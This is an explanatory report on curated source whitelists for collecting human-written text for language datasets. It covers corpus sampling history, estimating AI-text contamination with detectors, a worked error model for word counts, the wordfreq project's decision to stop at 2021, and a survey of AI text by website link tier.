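# Curated lists of human-written sources for language datasets: how clean they are and whom they represent

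## What a source whitelist is and how its errors are counted

A language dataset, or corpus, is a collection of texts or transcribed speech used to represent a larger body of language. Dictionary makers count words in corpora, linguists test claims about grammar on them, and companies train language models on very large ones. Until late 2022, anyone who gathered text from the web could assume that people had written most of it, apart from spam and machine translation. That assumption is no longer safe. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or revised.

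One response is to collect text only from places that still publish mostly human writing. A *source whitelist* is a list of the only websites, publications or collections a dataset may draw from. The alternative is a *broad web sample*, which is text from a general crawl of the web that isn't limited to approved sources. Many such samples come from *Common Crawl*, a non-profit archive that saves a large snapshot of the public web about once a month.

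*AI text* means text that a language model generated or substantially edited. Some studies count only fully generated text, so their figures are not always comparable. The *contamination rate* is the share of a collection that is AI text, and it depends on whether the share is measured in pages or words. If one paragraph on a page is AI text, the whole page counts towards a share of pages, but only that paragraph counts towards a share of words.

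### Who needs human-only text

Linguists need human-written text because they study human language. Corpus linguistics, as *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) notes, usually involves inspecting large quantities of authentic human texts. If a collection includes chatbot prose, a count of how often people use a word will include chatbots' uses too. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, needed text they could trust to be human so that they could compare it with chatbot writing. For English they used BE21, a British corpus modelled on the 1960s Brown Corpus, partly because its age made it "likely purely human-authored". They gave a range of models the first 500 words of each of its 500 samples to continue, and kept the remaining 1,500 or so words of each as the human reference. For Czech they excluded translated texts, since a machine might have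 done the translating. The maintainer of wordfreq, a dataset of word frequencies in many languages, stopped its data at 2021.

Developers of language models worry instead that earlier models increasingly shape the style and conventions of later ones. Visokay and colleagues point out that this happens because the crawlable web is a main source of training text.

People who build and test detectors also need text that people demonstrably wrote. A *detector* is a program that estimates whether a text is AI text. Its *sensitivity* is the share of AI text that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written text that it wrongly flags, which can't be measured without known human text. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of Russian-language detection, used archives from before 2022 for this purpose, but also found a problem with the method. A classifier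 given only an identifier for each document's source separated human from machine documents almost perfectly, because the two kinds came from different sources. Using a whitelist can lead to the same problem. If all the human examples come from newspapers and all the AI examples from a chatbot, a detector can score well by recognising newspapers.

### Source lists before chatbots

Compilers were choosing sources long before this, mostly because they lacked the resources to do otherwise. The *Brown Corpus Manual* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) describes 1,014,312 words of edited American prose published in 1961, in 500 samples of about 2,000 words each. Participants at a conference at Brown University in February 1963 drew up the categories, from press reportage to westerns, and gave independent opinions on how many samples each should have. The average of those opinions, with a few later changes,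 gave 374 samples of informative prose and 126 of imaginative prose. The compilers then chose samples within each category at random, mostly with a table of random numbers.

For most categories, the compilers chose from the holdings of two libraries, the Brown University Library and the Providence Athenaeum. For daily newspapers, they used the list of titles that the New York Public Library kept on microfilm, plus the *Providence Journal*. For some hobby and popular magazines, they used the stock of a large second-hand magazine shop in New York. These holdings worked as a whitelist, although nobody used the word, because in those categories a publication that no librarian or dealer had kept could not enter the corpus. Francis and Kucera also ruled out verse, drama, and any fiction that was more than half dialogue. The random step also involved some judgment. When a press article fell short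 of 2,000 words, the compilers added the next suitable article instead of simply the next one. For this reason, VARIENG's *Sampling techniques*, a guide from the University of Helsinki, says the press sections are not representative samples in the strict statistical sense.

The British National Corpus is a collection of about 100 million words from the early 1990s. The *BNC User Reference Guide* publishes the target percentages for its written part: 75 percent informative and 25 percent imaginative, and separately 60 percent books, 30 percent periodicals and 10 percent other material. The compilers picked half the books at random from a trade catalogue, *Whitaker's Books in Print*, to check their categories. They chose the rest from bestseller lists, literary prizes and library-loan records, and when monitoring showed that some subjects were falling short, they turned to the short-loan collections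 of seven university libraries.

The compilers did not make every quota proportional. Catalogues suggested that imaginative writing made up well under 25 percent of published output, but the compilers set its quota higher than its share to reflect the cultural role of literature. It came out at 18.75 percent of the written words. The British National Corpus guide reports broad agreement that a general corpus should ideally contain a high proportion of spoken language, but speech got 10 percent because recording and transcribing it cost so much more than acquiring text. According to the British National Corpus' page *Creating the BNC*, 124 volunteers at 38 locations collected the conversational part by carrying a personal stereo and recording their own conversations for two or three days.

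Trafilatura's *Compendium*, a guide that accompanies a program for extracting text from web pages, divides web corpora into those built only from known sources, those built by partly controlled crawls, and those built by open-ended crawls that move from site to site. It quotes advice from 2006 to restrict the crawler to hand-picked web domains, which was meant to avoid spam and poor text.

In a 1993 article, the linguist Douglas Biber gave the standard account of what selecting texts for a corpus is meant to achieve. He described a corpus as a sample from a larger population of language, which is representative to the extent that results from the sample reasonably reflect the whole population. The compiler therefore has to define the population before anyone can judge the sample. Biber also held that a stratified sample, which divides the population into kinds of text and draws from each,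 is almost always more representative than an unstratified one, because a purely random draw can miss the small kinds. In *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting*, Hashimoto and Nelson reviewed 709 descriptions of corpora in journal articles from 2010 to 2019 and found that many did not report sampling methods or even the number of texts.

In *Corpus Representativeness*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) refine Biber's earlier account. They separate the question of which texts belong in a corpus from the question of how many it needs, which depends on how much the feature under study varies from text to text. They treat representativeness as a matter of degree, which can be assessed only for a particular research goal. For example, a corpus of newspapers might be good for counting prepositions but nearly useless for counting swear words.

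These accounts deal with samples that miss parts of their population, which survey statisticians call undercoverage. AI text adds a different fault because it puts material from outside the population into the sample, which they call overcoverage. A whitelist typically reduces overcoverage but worsens undercoverage.

### Building a list

The compiler starts with the *target population*, the body of language that the dataset is supposed to describe. "English on the web" is too vague, because the English that people write is a different population from the English that they read. According to the British National Corpus guide, published text is a poor sample of what people write, since few of them write for publication, but a much better sample of what they read. *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (Egbert, Biber and colleagues, 2022) recommends describing the full population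 first, then the set of texts within practical reach, and then comparing the two. A whitelist is a set of texts within reach, and people are tempted to skip comparing it with the full population.

Researchers disagree about how finely to divide the population. Egbert and colleagues criticised the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a billion-word collection, because nearly all its texts are edited writing or scripted speech by professionals, while most Americans never write or speak professionally. Davies (2023), the corpus's creator, replied in a review of *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* that it claims only to be "balanced" across several broad genres. He added that people probably read more restaurant menus in a month than industry reports or westerns, and asked where the list of text types should end. The answer depends on the purpose, which is a reason to state it. The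 useful unit here is the *register*, a variety of language tied to a situation, such as news, conversation or legal prose.

The next step is to list the candidate sources, meaning every source that might contain part of the population. Catalogues, rankings and directories make this easy for published material, but they also introduce much of the bias. The British National Corpus's compilers had no usable statistics for unpublished writing, so they relied on intuitive estimates. Two quantities describe how much the choice of sources matters. *Coverage* is the share of the target population that the chosen sources contain. *Selection bias* is the error that arises because included sources differ from excluded ones. Low coverage does no harm if the excluded writers use language the same way as the included ones.

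The compiler then draws a random sample of documents from each candidate and estimates how much of it is AI text. Running a detector and counting the flags is not enough. If s is the detector's sensitivity, f its false-positive rate and k the true contamination rate, the share of documents that it flags is

q = sk + f(1 − k), and therefore k = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose that a detector with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02 flags 35 documents out of 500, or 7 percent. The estimate of k is 0.05 / 0.88, about 5.7 percent. If the false-positive rate on this particular source is really 4 percent, the same 35 flags imply only 3.5 percent. On a fairly clean source, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues found that one of their two detectors had fewer false positives than the other on government and university sites but more on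 .com sites. They estimated false positives from pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake, and a compiler can do the same with a source's own old pages. The compiler also needs to prepare the text the same way each time. In one of Kirichenko's tests, removing emphasis markers kept every word but changed which lines the software treated as headings, and a confident verdict of "machine" changed to "human".

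The size of the audit also limits its precision. In the dispute over the American corpus, Davies proposed checking 500 random texts to find articles without peer review, and that sample size is sensible here too. With a perfect detector and a true rate of 6 percent, checking 500 documents gives an estimate within about two percentage points, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the audit finds no AI text in 500 documents, the true rate could still be around 0.6 percent.

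After the audits, the compiler picks the *admission unit*, the level at which the whitelist accepts or rejects material. It can be a domain type such as .edu, a site, a section of a site, an author, or a single document. Large units take little work to audit, but they let in any bad material they contain. With smaller units, the whitelist can accept a good columnist and reject the rest of a bad site. However, each unit needs its own audit, and a single author may not have written enough for one.

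The admission rule should be based on facts about the source, such as who publishes it, when, and under what editorial policy. Lancaster University's *Representativeness, balance and sampling* explains that if compilers choose texts by their linguistic features, the corpus is skewed by design and cannot show how those features occur naturally. AI-text detectors raise the same problem because they judge texts largely by linguistic features. A rule that excludes every flagged document also excludes people who write like a model, and with them some of the human uses of words that models favour. For a linguist who wants to know how common those words are, this loss outweighs the benefit of removing machine-written text. Using the detector to estimate a rate for a whole source, and then admitting or rejecting the source as a whole, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

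Weights determine how much each source counts. Without them, the site that publishes the most words has the most influence, which is rarely what anyone wants. The British National Corpus set quotas before collection, which were a kind of weighting. A compiler can also apply weights after collection, when counting words.

Finally, the compiler audits the sites again after about a year, because a site that was clean when it was admitted may have changed its owner or its writing tools. If a site revises its archive, the new audit has to cover old pages as well as new ones. A compiler who cannot keep repeating the audits is better off freezing the list at a stated date and accepting that the corpus will age.

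### The two errors in a word count

Suppose the aim is a single number, the frequency of some word in the target population, in uses per million words. Write A for the word's frequency in human text from the listed sources, B for its frequency in human text everywhere else, and M for its frequency in AI text. Let c be coverage, as a share of words. The true figure is then

F = cA + (1 − c)B.

A dataset from the whitelist is a mixture. A share k_list of its words is AI text and the rest is human text from listed sources, so the count comes out at (1 − k_list)A + k_list M. Subtracting F and collecting terms gives the whitelist's error:

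(1 − c)(A − B) + k_list(M − A).

The term on the left is selection bias. It grows with the share of language the list leaves out and with the difference between the people on the list and those off it. The term on the right is contamination, the AI text that the list fails to keep out.

For the broad sample, assume that its human part has the same make-up as the target population. Its count is (1 − k_web)F + k_web M, and its error is

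k_web(M − F).

This assumption is generous, because Common Crawl doesn't capture everything people write and captures even less of what they say. If the population includes private messages or speech, the broad sample also has a selection bias. The formulas also assume that AI text uses the word equally often wherever it appears.

The next example compares two words. For both, the list covers a fifth of the population (c = 0.2), and AI text makes up 6 percent of the listed text and 24 percent of the broad sample. The word frequencies, coverage and contamination rates are all invented. The contamination rates are close to what Visokay and colleagues estimate for university and government sites and for the crawlable web as a whole, but those estimates are shares of pages with AI text, not shares of words.

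| Uses per million words | A word that models overuse | An informal word |
|---|---|---|
| A, human text in listed sources | 15 | 2 |
| B, human text elsewhere | 10 | 40 |
| M, AI text | 60 | 2 |
| F, the true figure | 11 | 32.4 |
| Count from the whitelist | 17.7 | 2.0 |
| Whitelist error | +6.7 | −30.4 |
| Count from the broad sample | 22.8 | 25.1 |
| Broad-sample error | +11.8 | −7.3 |

For the overused word, selection bias contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 to the whitelist's error and contamination contributes 0.06 × 45 = 2.7. The broad sample has no selection bias, but a quarter of its text uses the word at more than five times the human rate, so its estimate is roughly double the true rate. The whitelist's estimate is closer to the truth, but still far off. It would remain closer unless writers on the list used the word more than about 21 times per million, which is over twice as often as everyone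 else.

For the informal word the ranking reverses, and the whitelist has the larger error. Listed writers and models rarely use the word, but nearly everybody else does. The whitelist understates the word's true frequency by 94 percent, entirely because of selection bias. Contamination adds nothing because A and M are equal, so the error would still be −30.4 with k_list at zero. The broad sample understates the frequency by 23 percent, because a quarter of its text comes from models.

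The two parts of the whitelist's error, selection bias and contamination, can also cancel out. If listed writers used the overused word 8 times per million and others 12 times, selection bias would be −3.2 and contamination +3.1, leaving a total error of only −0.1. A nearly correct result for one word is therefore weak evidence that a list is sound.

### What more text and better weights can do

Collecting more text reduces only the random variation that comes from counting a finite sample. In a million words from the whitelist, the overused word should appear about 18 times, give or take four. In a billion words, it should appear about 17,700 times, give or take 133, or roughly 0.1 per million. Real words cluster in particular texts, so the true variation is larger in both cases. The error of 6.7 is the same at both sizes, because c, A, B, M and k don't depend on how many words the compiler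 collects.

Someone who knows k and M can correct for some of the contamination by subtracting the AI text's contribution and rescaling what remains. For the overused word in the broad sample, (22.8 − 0.24 × 60) / 0.76 gives the true value of 11. But M depends on which models people used and what they asked for, and it is rarely known well. Using 50 instead of 60 for M gives about 14.

Reweighting addresses selection bias instead, and it works when the list contains at least some of every register that matters. Suppose the informal word never occurs in formal prose and occurs 40 times per million in casual writing. Suppose too that the human text on the list is 95 percent formal and 5 percent casual, while everything off the list is casual. These assumptions reproduce the figures in the table, where A is 2, B is 40, and casual writing makes up 81 percent of the population. If the compiler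 counts the two registers separately and gives casual writing a weight of 81 percent instead of 5, the result is the correct human frequency, 32.4 per million. Contamination still causes an error. If AI text makes up 6 percent of each register, that error is k_list(M − F), or −1.8, a quarter of the broad sample's. With the right weights, the list would be the better source for both words.

This works only under three conditions. The compiler has to know the population shares, and nobody knows them for most kinds of unpublished writing. Casual writing on the list has to resemble casual writing off it, and a newspaper's comment section may not resemble a group chat. The sample also has to contain enough casual writing. In a million-word sample, the casual 5 percent would contain about two uses of the word, and the estimate of its frequency in human writing would depend on those two. A larger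 sample does help with this last problem.

Reweighting cannot make up for a register that is missing altogether. Visokay and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked how university sites would compare with others if all had the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions. The combinations that occur on .edu sites covered only 16.6 percent of that common mix, so they had to rely on their model's predictions for the rest. Among older corpora, the British National Corpus contains about four million words of everyday conversation, which a researcher can weight up as much as seems right, but the Brown Corpus contains no everyday conversation.

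## wordfreq and the choice to stop at 2021

wordfreq is a free software library that estimates how often people use a given word, in more than 40 languages. Robyn Speer introduced it in 2015 at Luminoso, a company that analyses text, where it helped to pick out the informative words in a document. Version 3.0, which Speer (2022) published as *rspeer/wordfreq*, improved its handling of numbers, and the data run to about 2021. In 2024 she announced that she would not update the data again, because she doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since then.

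Speer could have kept updating wordfreq by dropping the open web and using only the sources she trusted, which would have turned it into a whitelist. Her documentation shows which sources supplied each language, so readers can work out what that whitelist would have contained.

### How wordfreq combined its sources

In the *wordfreq* documentation, Speer lists seven main kinds of text: Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter posts and Reddit comments. For Chinese, she added a word list of unknown origin that comes with Jieba, a program that splits Chinese text into words. The web pages came from OSCAR, a collection drawn from Common Crawl. *wordfreq* therefore combined chosen sources with a broad web sample.

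Some other frequency lists used only Wikipedia because it was easy. *wordfreq 1.5*, a 2016 post on the blog of ConceptNet, a related project, argues that such lists misrepresent how common words are outside an encyclopedia. According to an earlier post on the same blog, "census", "1945" and "stub" seem very common if you count only Wikipedia, while in Google Books "propranolol", a heart drug, is ten times as common as "lol". On Twitter, a member of the band One Direction once posted a long row of ram emoji, and so many fans repeated it that the ram looked like one of the most common "words" on the site.

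The developers hoped to smooth out these biases by averaging over many sources. They required at least three independent sources for each language, and five for a longer list that included rare words. At first they took a plain mean, but one odd source could distort the result. For example, Twitter data made "rt", short for "retweet", look common in every language. Version 1.5 used a weighted median instead. ConceptNet describes this change as essential for adding Common Crawl, in which "log in", "this website uses cookies" and words about hotels were far too frequent.

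The final version used a method that Speer compared to the scoring of Olympic figure skating. For each word, the program discards the highest and lowest frequencies among its sources and averages the rest. It then rescales the whole list so that the frequencies add up to 1. The method needs at least three sources, and with exactly three, the estimate before rescaling is the middle frequency.

The method counts each source equally, regardless of how much people read or write it, so the resulting blend does not correspond to any particular population. Speer believed that combining sources and discarding outliers made the figures more accurate, but admitted that it was "unclear how one would measure this accuracy".

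### Why Speer stopped

In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer wrote that the web was now "full of slop generated by large language models", and that including it would skew the word frequencies. Her sources had always contained some spam, but according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*, she had found it manageable and often easy to identify, whereas text from language models passes for something a person meant.

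Her example was "delve". She cited a report by Philip Shapira that ChatGPT overused the word so much that its overall frequency had risen about tenfold. Later research supports the example, at least for scholarly writing. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 words associated with language models across six databases of scholarly publications and found that "delve" had risen to about 16 times its earlier level. Kobak, Gonzalez-Marquez and colleagues found an abrupt increase in certain style words in 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

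Some of that increase may come from the changing mix of journals in PubMed. Language Log's *The evolving PubMed landscape* points out that "delve" often appears in journals whose share has grown quickly. It is unclear whether this explains much of the rise. In any case, scholarly papers were not one of wordfreq's main sources, and a sixteenfold rise there doesn't imply a similar rise in news, subtitles or Reddit comments.

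The merging method would also have limited the damage from a polluted web sample. Suppose the seven English sources put a word at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 uses per million. wordfreq discards the lowest and highest figures and averages the rest, which gives 5. If AI text raises the web figure from 5 to 50, wordfreq discards the 50 instead of the 8, and the estimate rises only to 5.6. A plain mean would have risen from 5 to 11.4. But if AI text also raises a second source from 6 to 60, the estimate rises to 14.4, because the method removes only one high figure. The case for stopping is therefore much stronger if AI text has spread to several sources. Speer thought it had, and Research Live quotes her as saying that the output of language models "crops up everywhere".

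She also lost access to some of her sources. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data feed in February 2023, and Reddit began restricting its own in April. Twitter had previously sold researchers a cheap sample of 10 percent of all posts, roughly a billion a month. Nieman Lab reported that the new plans for large users cost from $42,000 to $210,000 a month, and that the most expensive one supplied a fifth as many posts at about 400 times the old price. Speer added that X's feed would contain nothing valuable even if the company opened it.

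According to Tunguz, in *Selling Data for AI May Be Publishers' Salvation*, Reddit was already licensing its content to model developers before it announced a deal with OpenAI, and expected more than $66 million from such deals that year. Speer therefore exaggerated in writing that Reddit sold its archives at a price that only OpenAI would pay, but a free word-frequency project could not compete with such buyers.

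Her last reason was that she did not want to help generative AI. People once had little reason to object when someone collected text in many languages to count words. Now, she wrote, they were right to suspect that anyone collecting their writing was training a model on it. Language Hat's *Wordfreq Shuts Down* quotes the end of her note: "OpenAI and Google can collect their own damn data." Choosing better sources would, if anything, have strengthened this objection, since a clean public collection of human writing is more useful to those companies than a dirty one.

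### What a whitelist would have kept

Speer's table of sources covers 44 languages, three of which (Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian) share one word list. The next table shows how many languages each main source served and whether a small project could still use it after 2023.

| Source | Kind of language | Languages served | Access after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 44 | Free |
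| Subtitles | Mostly scripted speech | 41 | Free |
| Open web | Mixed | 37 | Free, but contains much AI text |
| Twitter | Short posts | 37 | Too expensive |
| News | News reports | 16 | Free |
| Reddit | Longer comments | 13 | Restricted or paid |
| Books | Published books | 8 | Free, as word counts |

Four of the seven could have stayed on a whitelist, although none is certain to be free of AI text. Wikipedia and newspapers both contain some. Subtitles remain easy to get, since OPUS's *OpenSubtitles* page offers a 2024 release of the collection whose 2018 edition Speer used. But volunteers supply these subtitles through the website OpenSubtitles, which has sold AI transcription and translation since 2023.

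OpenSubtitles gives some uploaders a "Trusted" or "Sub Translator" badge, which it may withdraw from those who persistently use machine translation. A compiler could select by uploader, accepting only subtitles from badge holders. This would still let in some machine translation, because the site tolerates occasional lapses and some badge holders upload other people's work.

Book data is also still available. In July 2024, Google added new data to its Ngram Viewer, a tool that charts word frequencies in scanned books, and it now updates the data quarterly. The data covers the same eight languages for which wordfreq had books. Earlier in 2024, the news site 404 Media searched Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of ChatGPT, and found dozens of books. Most of those in the first eight pages of results seemed to be AI-generated. Google replied that none of the books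 had affected the Ngram Viewer, whose data then ended in 2019, but it did not promise to keep such books out later. The Ngram Viewer ignores words and phrases that appear in fewer than 40 books, but this does not correct the frequencies of common words that models overuse.

wordfreq's versions of these sources were already old. Speer took her book counts from a 2012 release and much of her news from 2014. A whitelist limited to the surviving sources would have needed new editions of most of them just to get as far as 2021.

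The bigger loss would have been in language coverage. Without the open web, nine languages would have had fewer than three sources: Icelandic, Lithuanian, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian, Tagalog, Tamil, Urdu and Vietnamese. Without Twitter and Reddit as well, 27 of the 44 languages would have had fewer than three, including Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Turkish and Swedish. Hindi, Tamil and Urdu would have had only Wikipedia, a situation the project was designed to avoid.

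Of the 17 languages that would have kept enough sources, ten would have had exactly three. English would have dropped from seven sources to four. Under the five-source rule of 2016, only Chinese would still have qualified for the longer list with rare words, and only because of the Jieba list, whose origin is unknown.

These numbers describe the sources that Speer already had, and a determined compiler could find others. For example, wordfreq had no Japanese news, although Japanese newspapers exist. Web text is also plentiful. The third version of the web collection from HPLT, a project that builds multilingual datasets, has 29 billion documents in 198 combinations of language and script. But someone who reads each language would have to choose and audit the sites before such material could be used in a whitelist. Speer had not needed to do this because the web, Twitter and Reddit supplied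 many languages at once.

A whitelist would also have lost most informal writing. Subtitles would have been the only informal source left in English. Slang is usually more frequent in film dialogue than in encyclopedias, news or books, so the figure-skating method would often have dropped the subtitle figure as the highest of the four, leaving an estimate based on two of the three formal sources. When Twitter and Reddit were included, the program could drop one informal source and still have others. Anyone who cut the list down to trusted sources would therefore have needed a new way to merge them, such as weighting by register.

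### Stopping at a date

Speer chose to restrict wordfreq by date instead of by source. With a date cutoff, a compiler can take text from anywhere, including the open web, as long as it was written before language models were in wide use.

Researchers who need reliably human text still restrict themselves to older text. For *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gathered 18 datasets, from legislation to user reviews, and kept only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected news, novels, marketing copy and other human text in eight languages, all from sources published before 2022. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used abstracts that an American scientific journal published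 between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 of the abstracts, then tested whether detectors could tell the rewrites from the originals.

Their results are a good argument for using dates. They trained detectors on a company's earlier models, set them to wrongly flag 1 percent of human abstracts, and tested them on 20 later versions. The detectors caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites by 18 of those versions, but only 26.6 percent of those by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

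This matters for whitelists because the compiler has to keep auditing them. Suppose a fifth of a site's articles come from a new model, and the detector catches only 3.8 percent of these, but the compiler still assumes it catches 99 percent. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector flags about 1.6 percent of all the site's articles. The formula for the contamination rate then gives an estimate of 0.6 percent instead of the true 20 percent, so the compiler would keep the site on the list. A date cutoff avoids this problem because text written before the cutoff cannot come from a later model.

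The compiler has to know when the text was written. A web page with an old date can contain new text, so the safest source is a copy saved at the time, such as an early Common Crawl snapshot. A cutoff also leaves in older machine-made text, including spam, automatic translations and the cookie notices that caused problems for wordfreq in 2016, but it removes nearly all text from the chatbots that led Speer to stop updating wordfreq.

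In return, the compiler accepts a different error, the change in people's own usage since the cutoff. In the earlier example of two invented words, an old broad sample that represented its own period well would be more accurate than both the whitelist and a current web sample, unless people's usage had changed too much. For the word that models overuse, the change would have to exceed the whitelist's error of 6.7 per million, or about 60 percent. For the informal word, it would have to exceed 7.3 per million, or about 23 percent. Few established words are likely to change that much in five years, although slang can.

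A cutoff leaves out new words, though. A collection that ends in 2021 cannot contain "ChatGPT". Oxford Languages' *Spring 2025 update* (2025) added terms such as "large language model", "brain rot" and "nepo baby" to Oxford's dictionaries. Dictionaries often add words years after people start using them, so some of these may appear in older data, but only at their older frequencies. A cutoff also misses new topics and the increased use of old words that those topics have made more common.

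wordfreq even contains a guess about the future. Speer wanted it to give sensible frequencies for years, which people mention more often when they are close to the present. She therefore had the program treat every year from 2019 to 2039 as equally current. That is a reasonable patch for numbers, but nobody can do the same for words that don't exist yet.

Data that stops at 2021 also cannot show how language has changed since, such as whether people's own speech and writing now include more of the words that chatbots overuse. If they do, people use "delve" more often now than in 2021, and the old count is too low even though it contains no AI text.

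How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone testing a detector's false-positive rate mainly needs text that people certainly wrote, and a program that needs to rank "people" as more common than "giraffes" can use old counts for a long time. But the same data are already nearly useless to a dictionary maker who wants to know which words are new. wordfreq is still in use. The main index of Python software counted about 408,000 downloads in a single month after Speer announced its end, though automated systems probably account for many of them.

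### Proposals for cleaner word counts

Culturomics, the study of culture through word frequencies in large collections of text, often examines what people are talking about now, so it cannot simply stop at 2021. In *Generative AI*, Kane, Correia and colleagues (2025) cite the end of wordfreq as an early sign of trouble for the field. They point out that older collections were also biased. For example, Google's book data give a prolific but unread author more influence than the author of a single bestseller. People wrote most of that text, and Kane and colleagues think researchers can correct for such biases, but they see no obvious way to remove AI text from the web.

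They first propose ranking collections by how likely they are to contain AI text, with editorial oversight as the main criterion. They put newspapers near the safe end, especially editorials and opinion pages, where they expect writers to develop their own voice. They also trust books from large publishers, but not self-published ones. Wikipedia is relatively safe in their view because its guidelines discourage articles written wholly by AI, although the guidelines are hard to enforce. Social media, with its automated accounts, is at the unsafe end.

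This is close to a whitelist, but Kane and colleagues base it on what editors are likely to do rather than on measurements of the text. Editors look for good articles and may not notice or mind that a writer used a chatbot. The ranking also favours formal writing, so a researcher who followed it would lose most of what ordinary people post online, which is what first drew the field to social media.

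They also consider a date cutoff, which they compare to using steel made before the nuclear age in sensitive physics experiments, but they accept that it cannot capture current cultural change. Another suggestion is that people who use AI should train it on their own writing to preserve some of their individual style. That might make online text more varied, but the AI's output would still not be human writing, and it could be harder to detect.

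Their most useful point for word counts may be the distinction between style and subject. If people use chatbots mainly to polish their prose, counts of "delve" will be wrong, but counts of "biodiversity" may still reflect what people care about. If chatbots also influence which subjects people write about, or if automated accounts publish in bulk, counts of topic words will be wrong too. So a source with too much AI text for a linguist could still be good enough for studying interest in climate change, as long as people chose the topics.

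The excess-word method that Kobak and colleagues used is one way to check. It compares a word's current frequency with the frequency expected from earlier years, and treats a sudden excess of style words as a sign of AI use. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate from this kind of analysis that AI had affected at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The method estimates a rate for a whole collection without classifying each document. It requires clean older text from the same source, which is another use for data from before the cutoff. It cannot distinguish AI text from human writing by people who have picked up the same words.

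A compiler could also combine a cutoff with a whitelist by starting from an old, broad sample and using the listed sources only to measure what has changed since. Bias that stays the same over time would then largely cancel out, but the result depends on how the compiler applies the change. In the earlier example, listed writers used the informal word 2 times per million and the whole population used it 32.4 times. Suppose those figures are for 2021 and listed writers now use the word 3 times per million. Adding the increase of 1 to the population's old figure gives 33.4, while raising that figure by the same 50% gives 48.6. To choose between these methods, the compiler would need a sample of recent informal writing by people outside the list.

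## Government, university and well-linked websites

The easiest way to build a whitelist is to apply a single rule that doesn't require anyone to read the sites, such as accepting every site with an address ending in .gov or .edu, or every site that enough other sites link to. People who use these rules hope that institutions with a reputation to protect, and sites that other people recommend, publish less AI text than the rest of the web. They generally do, but they hold only a small part of what people write online.

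### A survey of five million pages

The most thorough figures come from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5,118,347 pages on 505,974 domains from the 71 snapshots that Common Crawl made between January 2019 and August 2026. A domain here is a registered name, such as harvard.edu, with all the pages under it. Each page had at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, after software removed menus and similar material. The results don't cover single posts, short comments or anything behind a login. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched.

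Visokay and colleagues measured how well linked a domain is with PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised for ordering search results. PageRank gives every domain the same starting score, then repeatedly divides each domain's score equally among the domains it links to until the scores settle. A link raises a domain's score most when it comes from a high-scoring domain that links to few others. The final score is roughly the share of time someone would spend on a domain if they clicked links at random forever. The researchers divided each snapshot's ranking into six tiers. The top tier is the first 0.001 percent of domains, about 900, and the lowest is everything outside the first 10 percent. They took every domain in the top tier because a simple random sample would have contained hardly any.

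Two detectors scored the pages. Open Pangram, a free program that the company Pangram trained on labelled examples, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages with some English.

To confirm that flags on pages from before 2022 were mistakes, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of these pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them, but the commercial detector flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. They measured sensitivity on collections of text whose origin was already known, since nobody has labelled the AI text on the open web. They then extended the earlier calculation for k by estimating the contamination rate separately for each combination of language, page length, link tier and domain ending, and weighting each estimate by the number of such pages on the web.

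Overall, an estimated 24 percent or so of pages were AI text in August 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 22.9 to 24.4. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent in every version of the model that let the share of AI text change over time and the detectors' accuracy change after 2021.

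These figures depend mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, and the model treats Binoculars as almost uninformative on web pages. If Open Pangram consistently misses some kinds of machine-written text, Binoculars is unlikely to reveal the problem.

### Accepting well-linked sites

In August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages in the best-linked tier of sites contained AI text, compared with 13.2 percent in the next tier and 27.5 percent in the lowest. The gap barely changed when Visokay and colleagues gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain endings, so those features explain little of it.

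More than one page in nine on top-tier domains contains AI text, so a list of these domains would still be far from clean. The tier includes WordPress.org, Wix, Vimeo, Yahoo, Harvard, the *Financial Times* and the European Union. Several of these are platforms that publish other people's writing, and a rule based on links can only accept or reject each domain as a whole.

The top tier also holds only 2.7 percent of pages, or about 3 percent of the human-written ones. A compiler could raise coverage to about 29 percent of pages by adding the next three tiers, which contain universities, national news outlets, government bodies and regional organisations such as the Utah Bar Association. But the survey's figures imply that between 16 and 22 percent of the pages in this larger list would contain AI text, only slightly lower than the share for the web as a whole.

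The two lowest tiers hold 99 percent of domains and 70.5 percent of pages. They include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor, a pizza restaurant and a Zurich city council. These tiers account for 78.8 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021, so people compiling lists have good reason to distrust them. But most of their pages are still human-written, and they contain just over two-thirds of all the human-written pages in the survey. Excluding them removes most of the small businesses, local clubs and individuals who write on the web.

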